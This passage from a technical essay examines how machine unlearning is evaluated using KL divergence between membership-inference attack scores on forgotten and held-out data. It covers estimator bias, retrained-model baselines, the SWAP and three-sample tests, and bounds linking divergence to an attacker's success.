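Even if evaluators could measure the divergence perfectly, training would have trouble bringing it to zero, partly because unlearning also has to preserve accuracy. When the distributions match, the divergence is at its minimum, so its slope is zero. If the classification loss still has a slope there, a small step away from the match can lower the classification loss more than it raises the divergence. The weighted sum of the two is therefore not at its minimum where the distributions match.

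Suppose both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a gap $\Delta$ between their averages gives a divergence of $50\Delta^2$. Suppose also that the classification loss falls by 0.05 for every 0.01 that the forget set's average score rises, because confident predictions reduce the loss but also look like signs of membership. With equal weights on the two terms, training minimises $50\Delta^2-5\Delta$ and settles at a gap of 0.05, where the divergence is 0.125 nats. With ReMI's weights of 0.98 on the divergence and 0.02 on the classification loss, the gap would be only 0.001, but the network would have less protection against losing accuracy elsewhere.

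Another difficulty is that the attack responds differently as the network changes. An attack fitted before unlearning has learned to tell members from non-members by their features on the original network. As the weights change, the features of forgotten images may stop resembling those of either group, and the scores then depend on how the attack extrapolates. Refitting the attack makes the scores more meaningful but changes the objective, so a step that reduced the divergence under the old attack may increase it under the new one. The held-out scores in the repaired criterion also change.

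Different attacks can require opposite corrections. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a language model's internal activity when a question resembles the forget set, without changing the model's weights. Before redirection, five membership attacks all had an AUC of about 1.00. Afterwards, four of them had AUCs of about 0.25, because the loss was higher on forgotten examples than on unseen ones. The fifth attack, MinK++, still had an AUC of 0.71. Weaker redirection would presumably bring the first four closer to 0.5 and move MinK++ further away. The method also failed to activate on 14% of the forget-set questions, and changing the strength of the redirection has no effect on those.

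Gradients can also vanish. If the attack computes its score $s$ from log-odds $z$, then $ds/dz=s(1-s)$. At a score of 0.99999 this is about 0.00001, so an objective that depends smoothly on the scores may barely change those of the most recognisable examples. ReMI's loss, $-\ln(1-s)$, avoids this problem at high scores because its slope with respect to $z$ is $s$, which is close to 1 there. When the score is near zero, so is the slope, and the loss does little to adjust the shape of the distribution among very low scores. A histogram with hard boundaries has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because its counts don't change until a score crosses a boundary. Training on the log-odds with a smooth estimate of the divergence would help with both problems.

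Training in small batches adds noise to the divergence estimate. With 64 forgotten and 64 held-out examples per batch, sorted into 20 bins, chance alone would keep the estimate around 0.30 nats even after the distributions matched.

A small forget set creates the opposite risk, that training matches the scores too well. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, enough to adjust its responses to 40 photographs one by one. The photographs' scores could then match the held-out distribution while slightly cropped copies still scored as members. Scoring such copies, without using them during unlearning, would reveal this. An unusually low divergence estimate is another warning sign. With 40 forgotten and 3,250 held-out examples in 20 bins, the estimate would fall below about 0.13 nats by chance only 5% of the time, so 0.02 would suggest that training had fitted the scores individually.

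In experiments by Sula and colleagues, ResNet-18 and Xception needed more epochs to unlearn forget sets of 1% and 10% than larger ones. This doesn't settle whether small forget sets are harder to unlearn, because an epoch over a small set contains fewer weight updates, and each update may have been just as effective.

### A usable report of the divergence

A report should specify the estimator, including the bins and any smoothing, and the number of examples in each sample. It should also give the divergence expected by chance, estimated by shuffling the labels, an interval for the true divergence, and a tolerance chosen before the evaluation. It should justify the tolerance by explaining what an attacker could do with a difference of that size.

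For example, suppose 40 forgotten and 3,250 fresh held-out images, all scored on the unlearned model, give an estimate of 0.30 nats in 20 equal-frequency bins. If the true divergence were zero, the estimate would average 0.24 and exceed 0.38 only 5% of the time, so the test finds no difference. But by a rough chi-square calculation, a true divergence of 0.27 nats would still give an estimate of 0.30 or less about 5% of the time. The interval therefore runs from zero to about 0.27. Its upper end is below the estimate because most of the estimate is bias. If the tolerance was 0.05 nats, the result is inconclusive, because the interval includes values both below and above 0.05. By the same calculation, even if the true divergence were zero, the test would need about 150 forgotten examples to have an even chance of showing that it was below 0.05.

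## Would a model retrained without the data score zero?

The criterion treats unlearning as successful when the score divergence is zero. But the usual standard is a model retrained without the forget set. If the retrained model has a positive divergence, zero is the wrong target, and a method that reaches it produces a network that differs from the retrained model.

### When zero is the right target

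Suppose a company draws the forget set and the held-out data at random from the same source, then trains a network on the retain set alone. An example's score depends only on the network and the example. The network was trained on neither set, and both sets come from the same distribution, so their scores also have the same distribution. The true divergence is zero, although an estimate from finite samples comes out higher. In the experiments of Di and colleagues, retraining without a random 10% of CIFAR-10 came close to this, with an attack accuracy of 50.7%.

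The attack must also have no other way to tell the two sets apart. Tu and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the attack looks up each example in a table that lists which set it belongs to. This attack doesn't use the network at all, so it succeeds even against a model retrained without the data.

### Retrained networks with a positive divergence

Real forget sets are rarely random samples. Golatkar and colleagues removed 100 images of one class from CIFAR-10 and 100 photographs of one person from a set showing ten celebrities. They retrained two kinds of network on the rest and measured the errors on the removed images and on a test set covering all ten classes.

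| Retrained network | Error on the 100 removed images | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 19.3% | 14.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 25.2% | 17.5% |
| All-CNN, celebrities | 15.3% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-18, celebrities | 29.0% | 18.2% |

None of these networks trained on the removed images, so the gaps can't come from training on them. On CIFAR-10, the removed images came from class 5, which is dogs in the dataset's usual numbering, and dogs are easy to mistake for cats. With the celebrity photographs, the removal itself may have widened the gap. Some celebrities had only about 500 photographs, 100 of which went into the test set, so removing another 100 could take away a quarter of that person's training examples.

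The individual gaps are imprecise. With only 100 images, the error rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the difference between 19.3% and 14.6% could be due to chance. The gap of almost 11 points for ResNet-18 on the celebrities is harder to attribute to chance.

To turn the errors into a divergence, take a crude attack that gives a high score to every image the network labels correctly and a low score to the rest. For the first row of the table,

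$$D=0.193\ln\frac{0.193}{0.146}+0.807\ln\frac{0.807}{0.854}\approx0.008$$

That is small, but the divergence is much larger when the forget set is a whole class. After Golatkar and colleagues removed all the images of class 5 and retrained the All-CNN, it misclassified all of them because it had never learned to use that label. Its test error was 21.1%. The divergence is therefore $\ln(1/0.211)\approx1.56$ nats, even though the forget set had no influence on the network. To bring the divergence to zero, an unlearning method would have to produce a network that still recognises 79% of the images in the forgotten class.

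### People, classes and selected examples

When one person asks a company to delete their data, the records in the forget set resemble each other. They may all be photographs of the same face, taken with the same phone in the same few rooms. If the photographs are unusual, a retrained network will tend to be less confident about them than about held-out photographs, so their attack scores will be lower. If the retain set contains near-copies, perhaps because a relative uploaded the same pictures, the scores will be higher.

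*One-Shot Machine Unlearning with Mnemonic Code* (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without two of the ten classes and found that the network's loss distributions on those two classes differed slightly. A class excluded from training is therefore an imperfect reference for a class that the network has unlearned.

Choosing the forget set at random doesn't ensure that a retrained model scores zero if the held-out data come from a different distribution. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a retrained model classified 66.1% of a randomly drawn forget set correctly but only 58.7% of the test set. The task was to sort messages from online discussion groups by topic. The usual split of that dataset puts later messages in the test set, which may explain the difference. Because the retrained model did better on the forget set, many attacks would classify the forget examples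 as members of the training set.

Choosing examples by their attack scores, as Sula and colleagues did for ReMI, creates another mismatch. Suppose an image's score, in log-odds, has one part that is fixed across networks, perhaps because the image is easy, and another that varies between training runs. Suppose also that both parts are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that membership adds a constant. The highest-scoring tenth of the training images would then average 2.48 above the mean of all the training images, and half of that, 1.24, would come from the fixed part. A network retrained without them would therefore still score them 1.24 higher on average than other unseen images, and its score divergence would be about 0.4 nats.

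Forcing that divergence to zero would push the images' scores 1.24 below what they would be on a retrained network. An attacker who only knows how unseen images score in general wouldn't notice. But one who can estimate how each image would score if the network had never seen it, as in the attack of Hayes and colleagues, could recognise the forgotten images by their unexpectedly low scores.

### Matching the held-out data

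One remedy is to choose held-out data that resemble the forget set. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) recommends this for membership attacks on models trained on database tables, because an attack can otherwise succeed by detecting differences between the two sets of inputs. It also says the sets must not share any rows.

For a forgotten class, an evaluator can use test images from the same class as the comparison set. The retrained network of Golatkar and colleagues would misclassify all of those too, so the crude attack's divergence would fall from 1.56 nats to zero. However, a network that retains information about the class but can no longer output its label would also score zero. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) addresses this by examining the probabilities of the other classes, especially the one most similar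 to the forgotten class. It trains its attack on the outputs of retrained models and applies it to test images of the forgotten class. If the forgotten class is cars and a retrained model usually classifies them as trucks, the unlearned model should do so about as often.

Matching held-out data to the deleted data is harder when the deleted data came from one person. The best match would be records from the same person that the company had kept out of training, but few companies would have any. A company could set aside some of everyone's records in advance, but a deletion request would normally cover those too. It could instead use other people's records, matched on age, location or camera type, but that would account only for differences it had recorded.

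The per-example attack in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* avoids the problem by comparing each example only with itself, so the example's difficulty can't create a difference. However, the attack requires many training runs.

Tu and colleagues need only two arrangements of the data. In their *SWAP test*, an evaluator trains a model on the retain set and the forget set, unlearns the forget set, and records how much more often an attack flags forgotten examples than test examples. The evaluator then swaps the forget set with the test set, which must be the same size, and repeats the procedure. An example that looks like a member for reasons unrelated to training raises the difference in one arrangement and lowers it in the other. If the unlearning method is retraining, the two differences average exactly zero in theory, however different the two sets are, because both arrangements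 have the same retain set.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they report one minus this average for the strongest of several attacks, so a perfect score is 1. Retraining scored 0.993. The unchanged original model scored 0.587, which shows that the attacks were weak.

The KL divergence can't be averaged in this way because it is never negative, so the two mismatches would add up instead of cancelling. An evaluator could instead pool the forgotten examples' scores from both arrangements, do the same for the test examples' scores, and calculate one divergence between the pools. With retraining, each example would then contribute equally to both pools, and the true divergence would be zero.

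The SWAP test evaluates an unlearning method rather than a particular deletion, because half of its evidence comes from a second model that the company would never release.

### Using the retrained model's own divergence

Another remedy is to keep the mismatched data but replace the target of zero with the retrained model's divergence. If a retrained model has a divergence of 0.4 nats, the unlearned model should also have about 0.4. Both estimates use the same examples and bins, so they share most of the upward bias from small samples.

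A single retrained network isn't enough to set the target. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 100 removed images, the retrained All-CNN's error on those images had a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points across three random seeds. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) therefore uses the whole distribution of models that retraining can randomly produce as its reference for correct forgetting.

Even with a reliable target, equal divergences don't imply equal scores. Suppose held-out scores average 0.3, and forget-set scores average 0.4 on the retrained model and 0.2 on the unlearned one, all normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The divergence between forget-set and held-out scores is 0.5 nats for both models, so the difference between their divergences is zero. But the divergence between the two models' forget-set distributions is 2 nats.

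Tu and colleagues show that subtracting attack accuracies can fail too. In their toy example, a retrained model gives three forgotten examples scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, and the attack flags any score of 0.5 or higher. One unlearning method leaves each score 0.1 too high and another leaves it 0.2 too high. No score crosses the threshold, so both methods have the same attack accuracy as retraining and appear perfect. With the SWAP test, the average differences are 0 for retraining, 1/6 for the better method and 1/3 for the worse one.

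A safer test compares the forget set's scores on the unlearned model directly with its scores on retrained models. This avoids using held-out data and any mismatch they cause. It requires retraining, so it suits research on small networks better than routine deletion requests.

### Different ways of retraining give different models

Comparing with retrained models has another problem, which is that there is more than one valid way to retrain. Ribero and colleagues tested how much this matters using a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with ten random images as the forget set. For their reference, they retrained with the original model's settings, 10 epochs in batches of 128 images. They also retrained for only 5 epochs, and separately in batches of 256. All the retrained networks are free of the forget set's influence.

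For each procedure, they produced 5,000 models and divided them into ten groups of 500. They then compared each group with a group of reference models using two-sample tests, which check whether two samples come from the same distribution. The tests used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), its variant DrMMD, the hockey-stick divergence, and KALE, a smoothed version of the KL divergence. The hockey-stick divergence can tolerate small differences. With a tolerance of 0.1, it counts only outcomes that are at least $e^{0.1}\approx1.11$ times as likely under one distribution as under the other.

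The table gives the share of the ten repetitions in which each test rejected the procedure. The last column is for a different test, explained below.

| Procedure | MMD, DrMMD and hockey-stick, no tolerance | KALE | Hockey-stick, tolerance 0.1 | Three-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pruning neurons that respond to the forget set | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
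| Weakening weights important to the forget set | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Random labels, then the retain set | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retraining for 5 epochs | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Retraining with batches of 256 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Without a tolerance, every measure except KALE rejected both kinds of retraining every time. The distributions did differ, but not because of the ten forgotten images. Even with a tolerance, the hockey-stick test rejected the 5-epoch models every time, while it rejected pruning only once in ten.

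KALE is the measure closest to the one in the unlearning criterion, and it showed no difference in four of the six rows. Ribero and colleagues suggest that the ten-dimensional data may have made KALE hard to compute, or that the logarithm of the density ratio was unstable. The first explanation matters less for attack scores, which have one dimension, but the second could apply to them. An evaluator who used only KALE might have concluded that pruning matched retraining.

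Golatkar and colleagues' definition is more lenient than a comparison with one fixed training recipe. Their certificate $S_0$ can be any procedure that doesn't depend on the forget set, so retraining with a different batch size would have a divergence of exactly zero from a suitable $S_0$. Ribero and colleagues similarly suggest that unlearning should count as successful if the result matches *some* way of training on the retain set. Nobody has a practical test for this, because such a test would have to consider every possible training procedure.

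They propose a *three-sample test* instead, which asks whether the unlearned models are closer to the retrained models or to the original ones. With $M_u$, $M_r$ and $M$ as the distributions of unlearned, retrained and original models, the null hypothesis is

$$\mathrm{MMD}(M_u,M_r)\le\mathrm{MMD}(M_u,M)$$

The test estimates both sides, divides the difference between their squares by its standard error, and rejects if the unlearned models are significantly closer to the original. It never rejected either kind of retraining. Of the four approximate methods, only random labels passed. However, Ribero and colleagues used simplified versions of all four and warn against ranking the methods by these results.

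The three-sample test is easy to pass because it only requires the unlearned model to be closer to the retrained model than to the original. If the forget set's average score is 0.9 on the original model and 0.1 on the retrained one, and nothing else differs, an unlearned model with an average of 0.45 passes even though almost half of the excess remains. A model that overshoots, with an average below 0.1, can also pass because it is still closer to the retrained model. The test removes the false alarms about retraining, but it doesn't provide a score whose target is zero. It also has no KL version yet, because nobody has worked out how the two estimates vary together.

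### When training has several stages

Unlearning methods may be unable to match the retrained model for a more basic reason. Large language models usually go through several stages of training, each with its own data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies *local* unlearning methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set, without information about the order of the stages.

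Their theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than data points. Training has two stages, on datasets A and B. Each stage minimises the squared error on its dataset plus a penalty for moving away from the previous stage's weights. Training on A and then B generally gives different weights from training on B and then A. Both models then unlearn the same $k$ examples by gradient ascent, which changes the weights $\theta$ in steps that increase the squared error.

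With $X$ as the matrix of forgotten inputs, $y$ as their labels and $\eta$ as the step size, each step adds $\frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top(X\theta-y)$ to the weights. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels $y$, so the gap between their weights, $\Delta$, follows

$$\Delta_t=\Big(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X\Big)\Delta_{t-1}$$

Any part of the gap that lies along the forgotten inputs grows by a constant factor at each step. If the factor is 1.1, that part is 117 times as large after 50 steps. Yu and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on test data eventually exceeds

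$$c\,(1+\rho)^{2t}$$

for some positive constants $c$ and $\rho$. The proof requires the forgotten inputs to be linearly independent, the data to come from continuous distributions, and the test set to be at least as large as the forget set.

If the two models differ by more than $4\varepsilon$, at least one of them fails to match the retrained model to within $\varepsilon$ by this measure.

One objection is that a retrained model also depends on the order of its training stages, so each unlearned model should have its own target. The theorem still holds for long runs, because the two targets stay a fixed distance apart while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing. For short runs, the difference between the unlearned models could be the same one that retraining would produce. In practice, people keep gradient ascent short because long runs ruin the model.

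Yu and colleagues therefore ran short experiments on five Llama and Qwen language models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model was trained in four stages on following instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The first three stages always came in that order, but the refusal stage could come in any position. The models then unlearned the refusals with one of three local methods. The table shows how far the average log-probability of a refusal fell in three of the models after one epoch of gradient ascent.

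| Position of the refusal stage | Llama, 1B | Llama, 8B | Qwen, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 5.33 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 10.08 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 8.14 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.55 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method that Yu and colleagues report, forgetting was slowest when the refusals had come last, although they write that there was only one exception. The order also affected the side effects. For the two largest models, the change in accuracy on school mathematics problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between orderings. The same number of unlearning steps could therefore suit one model and barely change another.

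These experiments show that the outcome depends on training history, but without retrained models they can't show how far each outcome was from its target. The theorem doesn't cover methods that use the retain set, such as SG-Unlearn, methods that prepare for deletion during training, or methods with formal guarantees. It also doesn't cover ReMI, because ReMI's loss includes held-out data. It therefore doesn't establish that a model can never perfectly forget unless it retraces every step of its training, although Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, describes the work as showing this.

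The theorem also does not rule out a score divergence of zero. Two models can make different predictions on thousands of test examples and still produce the same histogram of attack scores on the forget set, so an unlearning method might meet the criterion for both training orders without matching retraining for either one.

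## What does a small divergence say about an attacker's chances?

An audit will usually produce a small positive divergence, such as 0.02 or 0.05 nats. Whether that is small enough depends on what an attacker could do with it. If an attacker sees only one example's score, the divergence limits their chance of guessing right. But this limit is an average over the whole forget set, so a few people could be badly exposed even if it is low.

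### One score at even odds

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to pick a random forgotten example or a random held-out one. The attacker sees the example's attack score on the unlearned model and has to guess whether the example was forgotten or held out. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* uses a similar game in which the attacker receives the example and the model instead of a score.

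Let $P$ be the distribution of forget-set scores and $Q$ that of held-out scores. The attacker's strategy is a set $B$ of scores to call "forgotten". The attacker is then right with probability

$$\tfrac12P(B)+\tfrac12\big(1-Q(B)\big)=\tfrac12\big(1+P(B)-Q(B)\big)\le\tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{TV}\big)$$

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest possible value of $P(B)-Q(B)$. An attacker who knows both distributions reaches this limit by answering "forgotten" whenever the score is more likely under $P$ than under $Q$.

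Pinsker's inequality connects this to the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{D(P\,\|\,Q)/2}$$

With a divergence of 0.02 nats, the total variation distance is at most 0.1, so the attacker is right at most 55% of the time. With 0.08 nats, the limit is 60%. Halving the limit on the attacker's advantage over a coin toss therefore requires dividing the divergence by four.

The proof starts with two bins. Let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of $P$ and $Q$ in the high bin. If $q=p$, the divergence is zero. As $q$ moves away from $p$, the divergence changes with slope $(q-p)/\big(q(1-q)\big)$. Since $q(1-q)$ is never more than 1/4, the slope is at least four times the gap between $p$ and $q$ in size, and integrating from $p$ to $q$ gives a divergence of at least $2(p-q)^2$. With more bins, those where $P$ exceeds $Q$ are merged into one and the rest into another. The gap between the merged shares is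 the total variation distance, and merging can't raise the divergence, so $D\ge2\,\mathrm{TV}^2$. *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) presents this argument and shows that no constant larger than 2 would work for every pair of distributions.

### When the divergence is large

At 2 nats, Pinsker's limit on the attacker's success reaches 100%, so the inequality is no longer any use. A bound that Bretagnolle and Huber (1978), in *Estimation des densités*, published still works there:

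$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-D(P\,\|\,Q)}}$$

To derive it, add up the smaller of $P(i)$ and $Q(i)$ over all bins, which gives $1-\mathrm{TV}$, and then the larger, which gives $1+\mathrm{TV}$. Multiplying the two sums gives

$$1-\mathrm{TV}^2\ge\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{P(i)\,Q(i)}\Big)^2\ge e^{-D(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

The first step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the sum in brackets is the average of $\sqrt{Q/P}$ under $P$, and an average of positive numbers is at least the exponential of their average logarithm. Here the average logarithm is $-D/2$.

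The table compares the two limits with the attacker's best success rate when both sets of scores are normal with the same standard deviation.

| Divergence (nats) | Limit from Pinsker | Limit from Bretagnolle-Huber | Best success with normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 55.0% | 57.0% | 54.0% |
| 0.08 | 60.0% | 63.9% | 57.9% |
| 0.5 | 75.0% | 81.4% | 69.1% |
| 2 | 100% | 96.5% | 84.1% |
| 4.5 | none | 99.7% | 93.3% |

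Pinsker's limit is the lower one up to about 1.6 nats. (In the earlier examples with 2 nats, the attacker was right 92% of the time rather than 84%, because the attacker had one example of each kind to compare.)

Neither inequality implies that an attacker will do well when the divergence is large. The divergence is infinite if even one forgotten example in 10,000 has a score that no held-out example ever gets. Yet if the scores otherwise have the same distribution, and forgotten and held-out examples are equally likely, the attacker is right only 50.005% of the time. The attacker can still be certain that the person whose example has that score was in the forgotten set.

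### How an average hides exposed people

A finite divergence, even a small one, can also hide this kind of exposure. Suppose 1% of forgotten examples score in a top range that only 0.01% of held-out examples reach, and the scores below that range have the same distribution in both groups. Then

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.0001}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.9999}\approx0.046-0.010=0.036$$

By Pinsker's inequality, the attacker is right at most 57% of the time, and the actual figure is only 50.5%. But a score in the top range is 100 times as likely for a forgotten example as for an unseen one. If the two kinds of example are equally likely beforehand, an attacker who sees such a score can be 99% sure that the example came from the forget set. If the attacker initially expected only one candidate in 1,000 to be in the forget set, the probability would rise to about 9%. In a forget set of 5,000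 people with one example each, about 50 people's examples would score in this range.

Suppose instead that both sets of scores are normal with the same standard deviation, and that the forget set's mean is 0.27 standard deviations higher. The divergence is again 0.036 nats. The attacker is right 55% of the time, but fewer than 1% of forgotten examples have a score that is at least twice as likely in the forget set as in the other set. This case looks worse than the previous one when judged by average success rate, although the attacker learns little from any one score.

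Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, make the same objection to judging attacks by average accuracy. They compare two attacks with the same average accuracy. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Only the first is a serious threat. They recommend reporting an attack's true-positive rate, the share of members it correctly identifies, at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

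Their own attack, LiRA (Likelihood Ratio Attack), trains shadow models with and without a given example. It then calculates how many times more likely the target model's output is if the example was in the training data than if it wasn't, and calls the example a member when this ratio exceeds a threshold. In principle, this is the best possible test for any given false-positive rate. LiRA identified ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates, and *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that it is still widely regarded as the leading black-box attack at extremely low rates. A KL divergence averages the logarithm of a ratio like this one, while the attacker looks for the few examples where the ratio is largest.

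A stated divergence does limit the true-positive rate. Let $t$ be the share of forgotten examples that an attacker calls forgotten and $f$ the share of held-out ones. Sorting scores into "forgotten" and "unseen" is the same as merging bins, so

$$t\ln\frac tf+(1-t)\ln\frac{1-t}{1-f}\le D(P\,\|\,Q)$$

Solving this for $t$ gives the highest true-positive rate that each divergence allows:

| False-positive rate | Highest true-positive rate at 0.001 nats | Highest true-positive rate at 0.02 nats |
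|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 1.2% |
| 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.40% |

At a divergence of 0.02 nats, an attack that wrongly flags only one unseen example in 100,000 could still catch as many as one forgotten example in 250. Random guessing would flag both kinds of example at the same rate. The divergence alone can't give a tighter limit, because two distributions with this divergence can produce exactly these rates.

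Averages can also hide differences between examples in unlearned networks. Hayes and colleagues had ResNet-18 networks forget 200 images from one CIFAR-10 class. A single attack used on all examples was right more than 78% of the time before unlearning and less than 55% of the time after the two best unlearning methods. Separate attacks for each example revealed large differences in vulnerability, and some forgotten examples had become easier to identify than before unlearning.

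### Which direction to report

The divergence in the rare-exposure example is 0.0095 nats when the held-out data comes first, about a quarter of the 0.036 nats in the other direction, because it is then an average over held-out scores, which almost never fall in the top range. An audit that reported only this direction would make the exposure look much smaller.

If we swap the two groups, so that 1% of held-out examples and 0.01% of forgotten ones score in the top range, the divergence with the forget set first is 0.0095. An attacker who sees a score in that range can be almost sure that the example was *not* in the forget set, which is usually less harmful than knowing that it was.

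Carlini and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simple attack that treats a low loss as a sign of membership. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the attack was right 60% of the time, which by Pinsker's inequality implies a divergence of at least 0.08 nats in either direction. It correctly labeled every example in the highest 1% of losses as a non-member, but only 48% of the examples in the lowest 1%, which it ranked as most likely to be members, actually were.

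The total variation distance is the same in both directions, so Pinsker's inequality holds for either divergence, and the smaller one gives the tighter limit on an attacker's average success. To measure the exposure of forgotten people, the forget set should come first, as it does in the unlearning criterion. Ribero and colleagues suggest taking the average or the maximum of the two directions when a test should treat both samples alike. The maximum would be 0.036 nats both in the original example and after the swap, so it would not show which group was exposed.

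### Limiting the ratio for everyone

A stronger guarantee limits the ratio itself, requiring $P(B)\le e^\varepsilon Q(B)$ for every set of scores $B$. No score can then multiply the attacker's odds that an example was forgotten by more than $e^\varepsilon$, even for the most exposed person. The guarantee also limits the divergence to $\varepsilon$, because the average log ratio can't exceed the largest one. Differential privacy uses limits of this form, but applies them in both directions and to everything a training procedure releases.

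The rare-exposure example needs $e^\varepsilon=100$, or $\varepsilon\approx4.6$, although its divergence is only 0.036 nats. If the held-out share of the top range were smaller, making the ratio a million instead of 100, the divergence would still be just 0.128 nats. The divergence stays small because it averages the logarithm of the ratio over all scores.

A common relaxation allows a small excess $\delta$, so that $P(B)\le e^\varepsilon Q(B)+\delta$. For a given $\varepsilon$, the hockey-stick divergence is the smallest $\delta$ that satisfies this inequality for every $B$. With $e^\varepsilon=10$, it is $0.01-10\times0.0001=0.009$ in the rare-exposure example and practically zero for the two shifted normal curves, although both cases have the same KL divergence. *On f-Divergences* (2018) extends the Bretagnolle-Huber bound to the hockey-stick divergence, so KL divergence can also give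 an upper bound on it.

A KL divergence also limits how many people can be badly exposed, though not how badly. Write $r=P(i)/Q(i)$. Adding $Q(i)-P(i)$ to each term of the divergence doesn't change the total, since both distributions sum to 1, and it turns the term into $P(i)\,(\ln r-1+1/r)$, which is never negative. The expression in brackets grows with $r$ once $r$ is above 1. The share of forgotten examples whose score is at least $\gamma$ times as likely under forgetting, for any $\gamma>1$, is therefore at most

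$$\frac{D(P\,\|\,Q)}{\ln\gamma-1+1/\gamma}$$

At a divergence of 0.02 nats, at most 1.4% of forgotten examples can have a ratio of 10 or more, and at most 0.55% can have a ratio of 100 or more. For the rare-exposure example, the formula gives 1.0% at a ratio of 100, which matches the true share.

### Fifty records of one person

So far, the attacker has had one score. If a person deleted 50 photographs, an attacker with copies could score all 50 on the unlearned model and use the scores together to judge whether the photographs were in the forget set.

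If the scores are independent, their divergences add up, because the logarithm of the joint likelihood ratio is the sum of the logarithms of the individual ratios. At 0.05 nats per photograph, the total for 50 photographs is 2.5 nats. The limit on the attacker's success at even odds rises from 58% for one photograph, by Pinsker's inequality, to 98% for all 50, by the Bretagnolle-Huber bound. With normal scores, the actual success rate would rise from 56% to 87%. To keep the limit at 60% for all 50 photographs together, the divergence per photograph would have to be at most $0.08/50=0.0016$ nats, which is far too small to measure with most forget sets.

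Total variation distances don't add across scores the way KL divergences do. Calculating one directly for 50 scores, each sorted into 20 bins, means comparing about $10^{65}$ possible combinations. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (2024) points out that this number grows exponentially with the number of samples, which makes direct calculation intractable. It is much easier to add the KL divergences and convert the total once.

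The scores one network gives to photographs of the same face are unlikely to be independent. If the 50 photographs are identical copies, the other 49 add nothing and the total divergence stays at 0.05 nats. Dependence can also help the attacker. Suppose each photograph's score has the same distribution whether or not the network trained on it, but the scores of forgotten photographs rise and fall together while those of unseen ones don't. Each photograph's divergence is then zero, but an attacker can still tell from the 50 scores together that the photographs were forgotten. An evaluator would have to compare whole groups of scores to detect this.

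The pooled score divergence is the wrong number to multiply by 50, because pooling can hide differences between people, just as it hides differences between single photographs. The pooled divergence is never larger than the average of each person's divergence, and it can be much smaller.

### Counting queries to tell two classifiers apart

Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, use the same addition rule for a different question. Their attacker queries a service that runs either the unlearned model or a retrained one, and has to work out which. They calculate the minimum number of queries under these assumptions:

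- The attacker knows both candidate models.
- Each query returns only a class label, which the service draws at random according to the model's class probabilities.
- The queries are independent.
- The attacker mistakes the retrained model for the unlearned one with the same probability $\alpha$ as the reverse.

The attacker's final answer has two possible values, so its distributions under the two models have only two bins each. The divergence between them is $(1-2\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}\alpha$. Processing the labels into an answer can't raise the divergence, and $N$ queries provide $N$ times the average divergence per query, so

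$$N\ge\frac{(1-2\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}{D}$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence from the retrained model's class probabilities to the unlearned model's, averaged over the queried inputs, not the score divergence. To reach an error rate of one in 1,000, an attacker needs at least 138 queries if $D$ is 0.05 nats and at least 69 if it is 0.1 nats. If $D$ is 0.1 nats on a forget set of 40 images, an attacker who queries each image once can't reach that error rate.

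The assumption of random labels does not hold for most classifiers, which return their most likely label or the full list of probabilities. An attacker who knows two such models could tell them apart with one query, by choosing an input on which their answers differ. Even with random labels, an attacker who chooses the inputs on which the models disagree most would need fewer queries than the average divergence suggests.

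The formula also guarantees little protection at the divergences Dine and Furon measured. In one experiment, a network that separates animals from vehicles had to forget all 5,000 aeroplanes in the CIFAR-10 training set. Their best result by this measure was a divergence of 0.48 nats on the forgotten images, which gives a minimum of 15 queries. Two networks retrained with different random seeds differed by 0.010 nats, which raises the minimum to 690. The formula therefore doesn't rule out using the available images to tell even two properly retrained networks apart, though doing so would reveal nothing about the aeroplanes. Dine and Furon warn that their calculation isn't a privacy audit, because it uses an average and a few forgotten examples may remain perfectly identifiable.

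The same calculation works for attack scores if the divergence per record replaces $D$. At 0.05 nats per record, an attacker needs at least 53 independent records to get both error rates down to 5%.

### What an auditor could state

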